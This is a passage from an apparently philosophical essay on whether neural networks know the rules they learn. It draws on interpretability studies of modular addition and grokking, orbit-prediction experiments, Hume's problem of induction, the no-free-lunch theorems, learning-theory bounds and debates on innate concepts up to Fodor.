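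The network was a *transformer*, the kind of architecture behind most language models, with a single layer. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 38 comes after 37. After long training it was right on nearly every pair it had not trained on. Nanda and colleagues then examined its weights and worked out its method:

1. **Turn each number into an angle.** Imagine the 113 numbers evenly spaced around a circle, about 3.19° apart. The number 100 is then at 318.6° and 50 is at 159.3°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle.

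2. **Add the angles.** The network has only cosines and sines to work with, so it combines them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

   sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

Here the total is 477.9°, a full turn plus 117.9°. A full turn leads back to the same point, which has the same effect as subtracting 113.

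3. **Compare the total with every possible answer.** For each candidate, at angle *z*, the network computes cos(*x* + *y* − *z*). This equals 1 when the angles match, as they do for 37, and is smaller for every other candidate.

4. **Repeat on several circles and add up the scores.** On the circle above, the wrong answer 38 is only 3.19° out and scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The network therefore uses five circles on which neighbouring numbers are much further apart, between 45° and 166°. If all five count equally, 37 scores 5 and 38 scores about −2.

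In the words of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the algorithm works by "representing numbers as rotations and composing these rotations together".

A pattern in the weights might have been a by-product, so Nanda and colleagues also removed parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five circles made the network's answers markedly worse. When they removed everything except the five circles from its outputs, the loss fell by 70%. When they deleted the ten internal signals that carry the cosines and sines, the network did worse than random guessing. These results show that the network depends almost entirely on the trigonometric method.

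The training examples were sums and their answers. They contained no trigonometry and did not require this particular method. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without *attention*, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the input, can solve the task without using the trigonometric identities. The method is also not limited to transformers that receive numbers as symbols. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found it in an image-generating network that does sums with pictures.

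### Grokking

Nanda and colleagues' network did not use the circles from the start. It soon got every training pair right, while its score on the other pairs stayed low. That score began to rise only after around 10,000 passes through the training pairs, and then climbed steeply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

The change was less sudden than it looked from the test score. At intervals during training, Nanda and colleagues deleted the five circles from the network's outputs and measured how much worse it did on the training pairs. For the first 1,400 passes the deletion did little harm, because the network had memorised the answers. Over the next 8,000 the harm grew steadily as the network shifted to the new method, although neither the training loss nor the test loss changed much. Then, between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, the network lost the memorised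 answers and the test loss fell.

The researchers trained the network with *weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. The circle method can produce the right answers with smaller weights than memorising can, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never grokked. With enough training pairs, it generalised without the delay.

In grokking, a network answers the training pairs correctly from stored answers after 1,400 passes through the data, and after 14,000 passes it gives the same answers using a rule. The two stages resemble Socrates' two guides, who both lead travelers correctly although only one knows the road.

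Singh, Misra and Orvieto explain the length of the delay by *inductive bias*, whatever makes a learner prefer one answer over another on unseen cases when both fit the training data. In *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026), they trained one-layer transformers on the same addition task and varied where each network applied *layer normalisation*, which rescales signals to a standard size. The network generalised fastest with normalisation just before the block of units that follows attention. Without normalisation there, this block can use the overall size of its input as a shortcut for memorising. When normalisation was applied instead to the inputs that determine where attention goes, the network did not generalise within 10,000 passes. Stronger weight decay and larger training steps both shortened the delay.

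The four main versions, including the one with no normalisation, all developed the same kind of periodic structure in their weights. In this experiment, a small change in architecture, with no change in the task, determined how soon the network found the rule and sometimes whether it found it in the time allowed. Singh and colleagues studied only modular addition with one family of training procedures, and they warn that the details may not carry over to other settings.

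### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Astronomers predicted the planets' positions long before anyone could explain them. Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later showed that the ellipses follow from a force between the planet and the sun:

force = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The formula also gives information that Kepler's ellipses don't, such as how hard the sun pulls on a given planet.

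Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learns to predict planets' positions also learns Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were almost perfect on systems it had not trained on (an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit). Its squared error one step ahead was about 1/6,000 of the error from repeating each planet's last position.

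To find out what these predictions were based on, the researchers devised an *inductive-bias probe*. In Newtonian mechanics, a system's *state* consists of its masses and their relative positions and velocities. The researchers made 100 small data sets of 100 examples, each pairing orbits with the values of a different simple function of the state. They fine-tuned a copy of the network on each set and examined its outputs for other orbits. If the network had organised orbits by their state, it would have given similar outputs for two orbits in nearly the same state, whatever the function. Instead, it often gave different outputs for such orbits, and similar outputs for orbits in very different states.

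Next they adapted the network to predict force. They first gave it the true forces at 1% of the points on the orbits of our eight planets, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One of them, cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), doesn't include distance. As a control, the researchers gave the true states to a simple method that averages the two most similar examples. With the same data, the search found Newton's law from this method's predictions all five times.

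Vafa and colleagues' design largely answers the objection that the task is unfair. A light planet and a heavy one follow practically the same path around a star, so the path does not reveal the planet's mass, on which the force depends. To address this, they included two true force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data, so only the distance varied within a system. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose movements do reveal the masses, and that network also failed.

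In their experiments with the board game Othello, networks trained on records of games nearly always chose legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the position of every piece, it often got the board wrong but still produced one with exactly the right set of legal moves. This suggests that the network had kept track of only as much of the board as its original task needed. The orbit network's original task didn't require forces, and Kepler also made his predictions without them.

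Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received an orbit with the correct force at 10 of its 450 points and had to fill in the rest, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most results were poor. Such models' training text contains plenty of material on physics and orbits, so they had probably seen the formula many times, but they did not apply it here. This is the reverse of Polanyi's case, in which a scientist can use knowledge she cannot yet state.

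### Whether the law was there all along

Two replies from 2026 dispute what the orbit experiment shows. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each as a separate symbol, so before training two neighbouring positions had no more in common than two distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that even after training, the network's representation of the symbols gave only a rough map of space, so it had little chance of finding a law that depends on accurate distances.

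Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers on simpler orbits with ordinary numerical coordinates, and varied how many past positions the network could use. They then fitted a *linear probe*, a simple weighted sum, to see which quantities they could read off from the network's internal signals:

| Past positions available | Fit for the shape of the ellipse (R²) | Fit for the force (R²) |
|---|---|---|
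| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

The network fitted a curve through all the points, as Kepler did, when it was given a long history of positions, but it represented the force when it was given only two. This makes sense because over short intervals Newton's law fixes the next position from the last two. Changing only the length of the history therefore changed how the network represented the same motion. The curve-fitting network also made better predictions, so selecting for accuracy alone would have favoured the network that did not represent the force.

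Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object more fundamentally, in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, that fine-tuning can destroy the knowledge it is supposed to test, because it changes the weights that store it. In their own version of the orbit experiment, they left the weights unchanged and used a linear probe. The probe's readings followed the inverse-square law with a correlation above 0.90, even on systems unlike those in training. After fine-tuning, the correlation was about 0.05.

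If this holds up, Vafa and colleagues' results leave open the possibility that the original network contained something of Newton's law. But a network may not use everything a probe can extract from it. Vafa and colleagues had already noted that many different quantities may be readable from the same signals, and that probing does not reveal which of them the network relies on. Nanda and colleagues resolved this problem for addition by deleting the circles and showing that the network then failed. The probe readings from the orbit network need similar support before they count as evidence that it uses the law. A law that fine-tuning wipes out so easily also fits poorly with Socrates' description of knowledge as tied down.

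### Denying and granting that networks know

The most generous position is that a network knows something if it gives the right answer. Fierro and colleagues find this view in a common test, which credits a language model with knowing a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". But the same model may answer "Berlin" to one wording and "Hamburg" to another. The orbit network poses a similar problem, since it gives excellent answers about positions and bad ones about forces. A reliabilist can reply that the network knows where the planet will be next, at least in systems like those it trained on, but not why.

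A stricter definition, which Fierro and colleagues take from the philosopher J. L. Austin, requires a belief to support correct predictions about related matters. Someone who knows which club a footballer has joined should also be able to say which league he now plays in. The orbit network fails this test, at least after fine-tuning. The addition network's success at addition does not settle whether it meets the definition. The natural test would be subtraction, which only means turning the second angle the other way on the circle. If the network could learn subtraction from a handful of examples, the case that it knows the rule would be much stronger.

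People deny that networks know anything for quite different reasons. Some argue that networks only have a collection of shortcuts. This describes the orbit network well, at least as Vafa and colleagues present it. The addition network is a clear counterexample, because it has one compact method that works for every pair of numbers, and that method was not in its examples.

Others argue that networks cannot have knowledge because they have no beliefs. Crispin Sartwell, who defines knowledge as merely true belief, holds that nothing counts as a belief unless it belongs to a system of related beliefs. The addition network has no such system, since it represents only sums. Language models are harder to rule out. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that their confidence was high when they were given good evidence but fell when they were given irrelevant evidence, which should make no difference.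 That is a defect in how the models handle evidence, but irrelevant information also sways people, and we do not conclude that people have no beliefs.

Linda Zagzebski's definition leads to the broadest denial that networks have knowledge. She holds that knowledge comes from acts of intellectual virtue, and that such virtues belong to persons who aim at the truth. Gradient descent reduces a loss, and neither of these networks aims at anything, so neither has knowledge under her definition, and no experiment on them could change that. Her view of what the word "knowledge" means is defensible, but it does not distinguish a network that has found the rule for its task from one that seems to have missed it.

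Whether the network's belief is justified is less clear. Fierro and colleagues suggest that a model's belief is justified if researchers can at least partly interpret how the model reached it. By that standard, the addition network knows that 100 and 50 make 37. Socrates, however, expects the person who holds an opinion to work out the reason for it. Nanda and colleagues did that for the network, which can neither state the reason nor examine it, so it falls short of knowledge in his sense. It still has more than the guide who merely happens to be right about the road, and is probably best described as having tacit knowledge of a single rule.

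## Why examples alone cannot settle unseen cases

The addition network's training sums are compatible with any answers to the other sums. For example, a table with the correct training sums and random numbers everywhere else fits them perfectly. So something besides the examples made the network learn addition. The same is true of every learner that goes beyond its examples, for a reason the Scottish philosopher David Hume recognized long before learning machines existed.

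### Hume's problem of induction

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume asked what leads people from things they have observed to conclusions about things they haven't. Bread has nourished them so far, and they expect the next loaf to nourish them too. If reason produced this expectation, he thought, it would rely on the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* calls this the Uniformity Principle. Hume's argument that nobody can establish it runs roughly as follows:

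1. An argument for the principle must rest either on pure reasoning or on experience.
2. Pure reasoning establishes only what nobody can deny without contradiction, and there is no contradiction in supposing that nature will change its course.
3. Any argument from past experience to future cases already assumes the principle, so it would be circular.
4. Therefore no argument establishes the principle.

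Hume thought people would keep making predictions because of *custom*, a natural instinct to expect a regularity to continue. Someone who has often found flame and heat together cannot help expecting heat on seeing a flame, just as someone who is injured cannot help feeling resentment. Hume traced all our ideas back to sense experience, but on his own account this instinct belongs to the person who has the experience and does not come from the experience itself.

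Most readers have taken Hume to mean that our predictions are unjustified. Don Garrett and David Owen read him as making a psychological claim, that we do not get from observed to unobserved cases by reasoning. The psychological claim is the one that matters for explaining how a learner reaches its answers. Even someone who can refute scepticism about our predictions has to grant that observations and logic alone do not yield them.

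### A learner without bias

In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that a learning program without bias can never classify a case it has not seen. He defined bias as any basis for choosing between generalisations "other than strict consistency with the instances" (quoted in Gordon and desJardins's survey of the subject). An unbiased learner therefore keeps every rule that fits its examples and no others.

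Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) illustrate this in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* with the task of learning to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of bowl. A rule labels every kind as tasty or not tasty, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

Suppose the learner's examples cover six of the eight kinds. Both hot bowls without a smell were tasty. Both cold bowls without a smell were not, and neither were the two dull, smelly bowls. Each example halves the number of rules that still fit, so six examples reduce the 256 to 4. The four agree about every bowl in the examples and differ only on the two bright, smelly ones:

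| Remaining rule | Hot, bright, smelly | Cold, bright, smelly |
|---|---|---|
| A | tasty | tasty |
| B | tasty | not tasty |
| C | not tasty | tasty |
| D | not tasty | not tasty |

For each unseen bowl, two of the rules that fit the examples predict "tasty" and two predict "not tasty." The split would be even whatever labels I chose, because each rule that fits the examples can be paired with another that differs from it only on that bowl. A seventh example would settle the seventh bowl but leave the eighth as uncertain as before, so an unbiased learner can only look up the labels it has been given.

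The hot, bright, smelly bowl is one feature away from a tasty bowl (the same without the smell) and one feature away from a bad one (the same but dull). Similarity therefore cannot determine its label until somebody decides whether smell or colour matters more. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the general point in 1954 that past cases always contain several patterns, which lead to different predictions. Even if we knew that the future would resemble the past, we would not know in what respect.

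Now suppose the learner has a bias and considers only *conjunctions*, rules that require certain features and ignore the rest, such as "hot and bright". There are 28 of these, counting the rule that no bowl is tasty. Only "hot and not smelly" fits the six examples, and it classifies both remaining bowls as not tasty. Four well-chosen examples would have been enough. According to course notes by Riddle (1999), the Candidate-Elimination algorithm, which keeps track of all the rules that fit its examples, generalises by assuming that the target is a conjunction. That assumption does not come from the examples, just as the one-weight network's restriction to multiplication did not come from its single example of a doubled square.

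### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved a result that extends the oatmeal example to every learning algorithm. In its simplest form, it concerns a finite number *N* of possible inputs, each with one of two labels. Take any algorithm *A* and any set of training inputs that leaves out at least one of the *N*. A *target function* *f* gives every input its true label. The algorithm receives the labels of the training inputs and chooses a rule, and its error is the share of the unseen inputs that this rule gets wrong. There are 2ᴺ possible target functions. The theorem is that, if all of them count equally,

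(1 / 2ᴺ) × (sum over every *f* of the error of *A* on *f*) = 1/2

This holds for every algorithm, so none does better on average than tossing a coin. In the oatmeal example, any prediction for the last two bowls is entirely right under one of the four remaining rules, half right under two and entirely wrong under one, so the average error is (0 + ½ + ½ + 1) / 4 = ½. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also state a version for noisy labels, which averages over all the probabilities each label could have.

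Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, applied the result to *cross-validation*, a standard way of choosing between learning methods by testing each on examples held back from its training. He compared it with "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the method that did worst. Loosely speaking, each procedure beats the other on equally many targets. This depends on how one measures error. In a working paper, Wolpert notes that some algorithms do have an a priori advantage under other measures, such as squared error.

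The two procedures need not be equally good in practice, and Wolpert never claimed that they were. They come out equal on an average that gives every target function the same weight. This amounts to tossing a fair coin for the label of each input, so no label carries any information about another, and all learners do equally badly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote an early reply by Rao and colleagues, who called this a random universe "in which learning is impossible".

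Giving every possibility equal weight is a strong assumption, even though it looks neutral. Suppose someone draws a ball from an urn of black and white balls 100 times, putting it back each time, and it is always white. If every sequence of colours was equally likely at the start, the chance that the next ball is white is still 1/2. Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace instead treated every *proportion* of white balls in the urn as equally likely, which gives (100 + 1) / (100 + 2), or about 0.99. Both assumptions spread weight evenly, but only the second allows learning from experience.

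Wolpert (2023), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, objects that thousands of experiments in statistical physics contradict the even spread over proportions. He may be right about the physics, but anyone who learns this from experiments has already given up the even spread over sequences, under which the result of one experiment gives no information about the next.

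Wolpert also argued that the burden of proof lies with the user of an algorithm, who has to show that the world's problems suit it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the burden is Wolpert's, because he claims that all algorithms are equivalent and so has to justify the equal weights, or any other weighting of possible worlds. I think they are right, but this doesn't weaken the case for inductive bias, because a weaker theorem supports it without averaging over possible worlds. For any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some problem on which it does badly while another algorithm does well. In the version in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's standard textbook, a learner that sees no more than half of the possible inputs has an expected error of at least a quarter on some problem that another learner solves without mistakes.

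### What learning theory can still justify

Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain how there can be a mathematical theory of which algorithms are good even though no algorithm is best everywhere. They distinguish two kinds of learner. A *data-only* learner takes examples and returns a rule, so any bias it has must be built in. A *model-dependent* learner takes both examples and a model, which is a class of candidate rules that the user must specify. The no-free-lunch theorems apply to data-only learners, and a model-dependent learner becomes one only when someone supplies a model.

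Their main example is *empirical risk minimisation*, which picks the candidate that makes the fewest errors on the training examples. If there are |*F*| candidates and *n* independent examples, then on average

error of the chosen rule − error of the best candidate ≤ √(ln |*F*| / 2*n*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 examples, the chosen rule is on average within about 6 percentage points of the best one, whatever the world is like. The reverse procedure, which picks the candidate with the most errors, is equally close to the worst one. Someone who has a model therefore has a good reason to pick the candidate with the fewest errors.

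The guarantee of coming close to the best of the 1,000 candidates is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem. It would still hold in Wolpert's random universe, but it would be useless there because the best and worst candidates would both be wrong about half the time.

This reply also changes what an answer to Hume's problem requires. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that Hume wrongly inferred "there is one assumption that every inductive inference needs" from "every inductive inference needs some assumption". A person predicting oatmeal has to assume something about oatmeal, but need not defend the uniformity of nature. A sceptic can still ask why that person believes the assumption about oatmeal. If she learned it from earlier breakfasts, she relied on another assumption then. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this, and *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise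 argues that a method can have a justification relative to a model, but no model has an absolute justification. Their reply defends the algorithms, but the bias still has to come from outside the data, as Mitchell found.

### How many examples a bias saves

A standard result in learning theory puts a number on the value of a restricted class. Let *H* be the *hypothesis space*, the set of rules the learner is able to arrive at, and |*H*| the number of rules in it. Let ε be the largest error the user will tolerate, and δ the largest acceptable chance of exceeding it. Then it is enough to have *m* examples, where

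*m* ≥ (ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The result rests on these assumptions:

- *H* is finite, and nobody adjusts it after seeing the examples.
- The true rule is in *H*, and the labels contain no mistakes.
- The learner returns a rule that fits every example.
- Training cases and later cases are independent draws from the same source.

To derive the formula, we call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad rule fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all *m* with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). There are at most |*H*| bad rules, so the chance that at least one of them fits all the examples is at most |*H*| × e^(−ε*m*). Requiring this bound to be at most δ and solving for *m* gives the formula.

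Now take 20 yes-or-no features, which make 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs, and set ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05:

| Rules allowed | Size of *H* | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible rule | 2^1,048,576, a number with over 315,000 digits | about 7.3 million |
| Conjunctions only | about 3.5 billion | about 250 |

A conjunction can require, forbid or ignore each feature, which gives 3²⁰ rules, plus the one that is never true. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of rules, so doubling the number of rules adds only about seven examples. But the class of all rules is so large that, even with the logarithm, learning would take too many examples to be practical.

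The 7.3 million figure is about seven times the number of possible inputs. It is sufficient, but the true minimum is lower. If all inputs are equally common, a learner that stored every label it saw and guessed the rest would reach 10% error after about 1.7 million random draws. By then it would have seen four-fifths of all inputs, so its accuracy would come almost entirely from storage. The learner restricted to conjunctions sees fewer than one input in 4,000.

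### Too narrow and too wide

The saving depends on the true rule being in the class. Suppose bowls are tasty when they are hot or smelly but not both. No conjunction expresses this rule. If all kinds of bowl are equally common, the best conjunctions, such as "hot and not smelly", misclassify a quarter of them, and no number of examples will reduce that error.

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes the trade-off with two quantities. *Approximation error* is the error of the best rule in the class, and *estimation error* is how much worse the learner's chosen rule is than that one. A narrow class risks a large approximation error, called *underfitting*. Widening the class can reduce this error, but it gives the learner more ways to fit chance features of its examples, so estimation error tends to rise, which is called *overfitting*.

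They illustrate the choice of a class of rules with a shopper at the Groningen market who judges mangoes by colour and softness. Each mango is a point in a square, with colour running from dark green to dark brown along one side and softness from rock hard to mushy along the other. If the class contains only straight lines across the square, the shopper needs few mangoes to learn from, but she cannot mark off a patch in the middle, where the good ones may well be. Quadratic curves include ellipses, which can mark off such a patch. Polynomial curves of every degree can fit any sample, so they give no guarantee about the next mango. Mathematics can show how many more examples a wider class needs, but not whether a narrow class contains a good rule, which the shopper has to judge from what she knows about mangoes.

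Limiting the class is a *restriction bias*, which rules out some hypotheses altogether. A *preference bias* keeps them all but ranks them. *Structural risk minimisation*, for example, arranges classes from simple to complex and adds a penalty for complexity to each rule's training error. The shopper would then choose an ellipse over a straight line only if it reduced the error on her mangoes by more than it increased the penalty.

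A preference can save examples much as a restriction does. One way to express it is as a *prior*, a weight that each rule receives before the learner sees the data, with all the weights adding up to 1 at most. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, cite a bound for this case. With probability at least 1 − δ, a rule *h* with prior weight P(*h*) satisfies

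true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(*h*)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the true error of a rule with a prior weight of one in a thousand is at most about 7 percentage points above its training error. For a rule with a weight of 1 in 10³⁰⁰, the margin is 59 points, which is too wide to be useful. The learner can still choose the unlikely rule, but it would need far more evidence to do so safely.

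Large neural networks can represent practically any function, so their hypothesis space rules out very little, and they need a preference bias to choose among the functions that fit the examples. In the addition network, weight decay supplied this bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that their separation of method from model is unclear here, because gradient descent tends to find some of the many solutions that fit rather than others. Why it tends to find the ones that generalise is a separate problem.

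### What a learner is able to find

A learner can learn only the concepts in its hypothesis space. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, called this a fundamental difficulty because a program with a fixed language for describing concepts may be unable to describe a new one, and so unable to learn it. They proposed letting the program extend its language, using various sources of knowledge to suggest extensions. This can bring more concepts within the program's range, but the program then depends on that knowledge and still cannot learn a concept that the extended language cannot express.

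Meno's slave had the same difficulty while he answered in numbers, because the correct answer was not among those he was considering. He made progress only after Socrates let him point to a line instead.

The boy could test a line without already knowing the answer. But Meno was right that a search has to start with something, and what it starts with limits what it can find. Jerry Fodor later based an argument for innate concepts on that limit.

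A learner can have the right answer among its candidates without knowing which candidate is right. The unbiased oatmeal learner starts with the true rule in its hypothesis space, along with 255 false ones, and it knows nothing about oatmeal. At the other extreme, a designer could give the learner only the true rule. It would then need no examples, because it would have contained the answer from the start, much as in the latent-knowledge reading of Plato. Learners that really learn fall somewhere between these extremes and rely on both their starting structure and the examples.

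### How specific the bias must be, and where it comes from

The logic does not determine where a learner must fall between those extremes. The restriction to conjunctions is not specific to oatmeal, and would work equally well for diagnosing diseases if diseases followed conjunctive rules. Goldblum and colleagues argue that a general preference for simple patterns can serve many unrelated problems, because real data are far more regular than randomly labelled data.

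A bias can be only so general. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) sets out an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam against a universal learner. For any program that predicts 0s and 1s by giving a probability for each next digit, we can build a sequence whose next digit is always the one the program gives the lower probability, or either one if the two are equal. The program never gives the correct digit a probability above one half, so it never learns the sequence. Yet a computer can carry out the rule that generates the sequence, so another program could predict every digit. Therefore, no program can learn all the patterns that programs can produce.

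However, the sequence in this proof is built to make one particular program fail, and there is no reason to think that natural problems arise that way. A bias that fails on such a sequence may still work on nearly every problem a learner meets.

Mitchell's argument requires only that the bias exist before the examples in question. It may come from a designer, evolution, or random starting weights. It may also come from earlier learning, but that learning needed a bias of its own, so the chain must end in something the learner did not learn. Empiricists can accept this, because the unlearned part might be as slight as Hume's custom. They already grant the learner general means of learning, which count as a bias under Mitchell's definition. To establish their view, nativists have to show that a general bias is not enough for some particular subject, such as grammar.

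## What innate means, and what answers to it in a network

Nativists and empiricists can agree that every learner starts with something unlearned, but they disagree about what it is like and how much it contains. The word "innate" does little to clarify this disagreement. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, cites a count of more than two dozen uses of the word and defines it as "acquired independently of learning". Buckner, in *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning*, similarly defines it simply as "not learned".

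"Not learned" cannot be the whole definition of innate, because a scar isn't learned but isn't innate either. Philosophers have proposed several ways to complete the definition, and networks are good cases for testing them because engineers know exactly what they put in.

### Tendencies and inborn diseases

In 1689 John Locke objected that if a truth is innate whenever the mind can know it, then every truth anyone learns is innate. Leibniz replied in *New Essays on Human Understanding*, which he wrote around 1704, by comparing the mind to a block of marble. A sculptor can carve any figure from a plain block. But if the veins in a block trace the figure of Hercules, then Hercules is in a way innate in it, although the sculptor still has to uncover the veins and polish the stone. Leibniz thought ideas are innate in us as tendencies of this kind.

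Leibniz's comparison of the mind to veined marble answers Locke, because a plain block can take any figure, while the veined block is disposed towards one. The comparison also illustrates a preference bias fairly well. It doesn't settle how far the veins must determine the statue's shape before we call the statue innate.

The philosopher Stephen Stich gave a more exact account in *Innate Ideas* (1975). He started from a remark by Descartes, who compared innate ideas to diseases that run in families. A baby in such a family may be healthy, but we still call the disease innate if the child was disposed from the beginning to develop symptoms at the appropriate age in the normal course of events. An innate belief would then be one that a person is disposed from the beginning to acquire in the normal course of events.

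This definition is too broad. It would classify as innate the belief that water is wet, which nearly every child acquires by touching water. Similarly, image-recognition networks trained on almost any large collection of photographs develop units in their first layers that respond to edges. Edge detectors are therefore innate in these networks by Stich's definition, even though the starting weights contained none and the photographs were needed to produce them.

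### Primitives and insensitive development

Richard Samuels argues that innate mental structures are *primitive*, meaning that psychology has to refer to them but cannot explain how a person acquired them. Biology may explain how a primitive structure grew, but no process of learning, perceiving or reasoning does. The belief that water is wet is not primitive, because perception explains it. But if someone swallowed a pill and woke up knowing Latin, no psychological process would explain the knowledge, and yet it would hardly be innate. Samuels therefore adds that a person must acquire an innate structure in the normal course of development.

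For a network, training corresponds to psychology. A feature is primitive if training does not explain how the network acquired it, and an engineer can usually check this.

André Ariew drew on biology to argue that a trait is innate to the degree that its development is insensitive to differences in the environment. An eastern phoebe that never hears another bird still grows up to sing the normal song of its species, but a zebra finch raised the same way does not. This definition suggests testing for innateness by varying the upbringing and seeing what changes. But the belief that water is wet also survives most changes of upbringing, as do edge detectors, even though both can be learned.

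Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence focus on what a learner starts with, and uses to acquire everything else, rather than on the word "innate". Nativists think this unlearned stock includes many *domain-specific* items, which serve one subject such as number or faces, while empiricists think it includes hardly any. On this reading, the two sides can agree about what "innate" means and still disagree about what people start with. This seems a more accurate description of the dispute than a disagreement over whether the mind is blank. Laurence and Margolis, whom Buckner cites, complain that if empiricism meant denying all innate structure, there would be no empiricists.

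### Innate knowledge and innate means of learning

What nativists consider innate can include mechanisms for learning as well as knowledge. Marcus, a psychologist and nativist, says these mechanisms make up a significant part of an animal's inborn equipment. He cites evidence for both inborn knowledge and inborn learning mechanisms. Newborn chicks seem to recognise faces, and human fetuses late in pregnancy can tell a face from an upside-down one. Infants a few months old can pick up an abstract rule from two minutes of an artificial language, which looks more like a learning mechanism.

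One way to tell innate knowledge from an innate means of learning is to ask what the learner could do before it had any experience of the subject. With innate knowledge, it could already give some right answers. An innate means of learning affects which answers the learner reaches, but only once it has experience to learn from. The restriction to conjunctions in the oatmeal example was a means of learning, because the learner could not use it to predict anything about a bowl until it had seen the first examples.

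The line between having knowledge and having a means of learning is not perfectly sharp, because a means of learning can contain information about the world. If a learner is restricted to conjunctive rules and such rules happen to hold in some field, the restriction suits the field either by luck or because the designer knew something about it. But a learner can benefit from its designer's knowledge without having it.

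### Fodor's argument that nobody can learn a new concept

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that learning cannot extend the range of what a person is able to think. Suppose someone has to learn the invented word "blick" from examples, and that a blick is a bowl of oatmeal that is hot and not smelly. Fodor's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about which things fall under it and to test them against examples.
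2. A learner can form a hypothesis only if she can already represent what it says. To try out "blicks are hot and not smelly", she needs "hot" and "smelly".
3. The hypothesis she ends up with, if it is correct, has the same content as the concept she was supposed to learn.
4. So she could already represent that content before she learned anything.
5. Therefore learning never provides a concept that the learner could not already express, and any concept that is not a combination of others must be unlearned.

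This is harmless for "blick", which the learner assembles from parts, but startling for a concept that has no parts. Fodor came to think that most everyday concepts have no parts, so even "carburettor" might be innate.

The argument is valid, and premises 2 and 3 are hard to fault, so its soundness depends mainly on premise 1. Fodor defended that premise by saying that nobody had another account of learning.

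Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, thinks that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, has removed this defence. Gradient descent needs no list of hypotheses written beforehand, which designers of other learning programs often supply, and the network does not compare one whole rule with another. Rothschild points out that the same procedure, with different data and architectures, produces systems that write, generate images and play games. He concludes that this procedure undermines the argument, which he traces from the *Meno* to Fodor, that nativism must be true because no account of learning can work.

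One could reply that the hypotheses are still there implicitly, because a network's architecture fixes which functions its weights can produce, and training only moves it from one of these to another. The one-weight network could learn to double or triple a square's side length, but no setting of its weight would make it return the square's area. If a network counts as able to represent every function that some setting of its weights would produce, Fodor's conclusion still holds.

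However, that sense of "able to represent" is too weak to support a claim about innate concepts. A child who knows the alphabet has all the letters needed to spell out *Middlemarch*, but she does not thereby know the novel. Similarly, the addition network's architecture always permitted a method that places numbers on circles, but before training no number had a place on any circle, and the network could not use such positions to calculate. Fodor's argument applies only to a learner that represents the right answer while it is still a candidate, but in gradient descent the network computes only the function that its present weights give it.

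Fodor had another reply, which was to deny that such a process is learning. He distinguished learning, where the result depends rationally on the evidence, from triggering, as when a newly hatched duckling becomes attached to the first large moving thing it sees. In the networks here, gradient descent seems to do more than trigger concepts. If we change the labels, the same network learns a different function that fits the new labels, so the evidence shapes what it learns.

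Fodor's argument survives only as the claim that a learner can't learn anything outside its hypothesis space. This limit is severe for a network with one weight and very loose for a large one.

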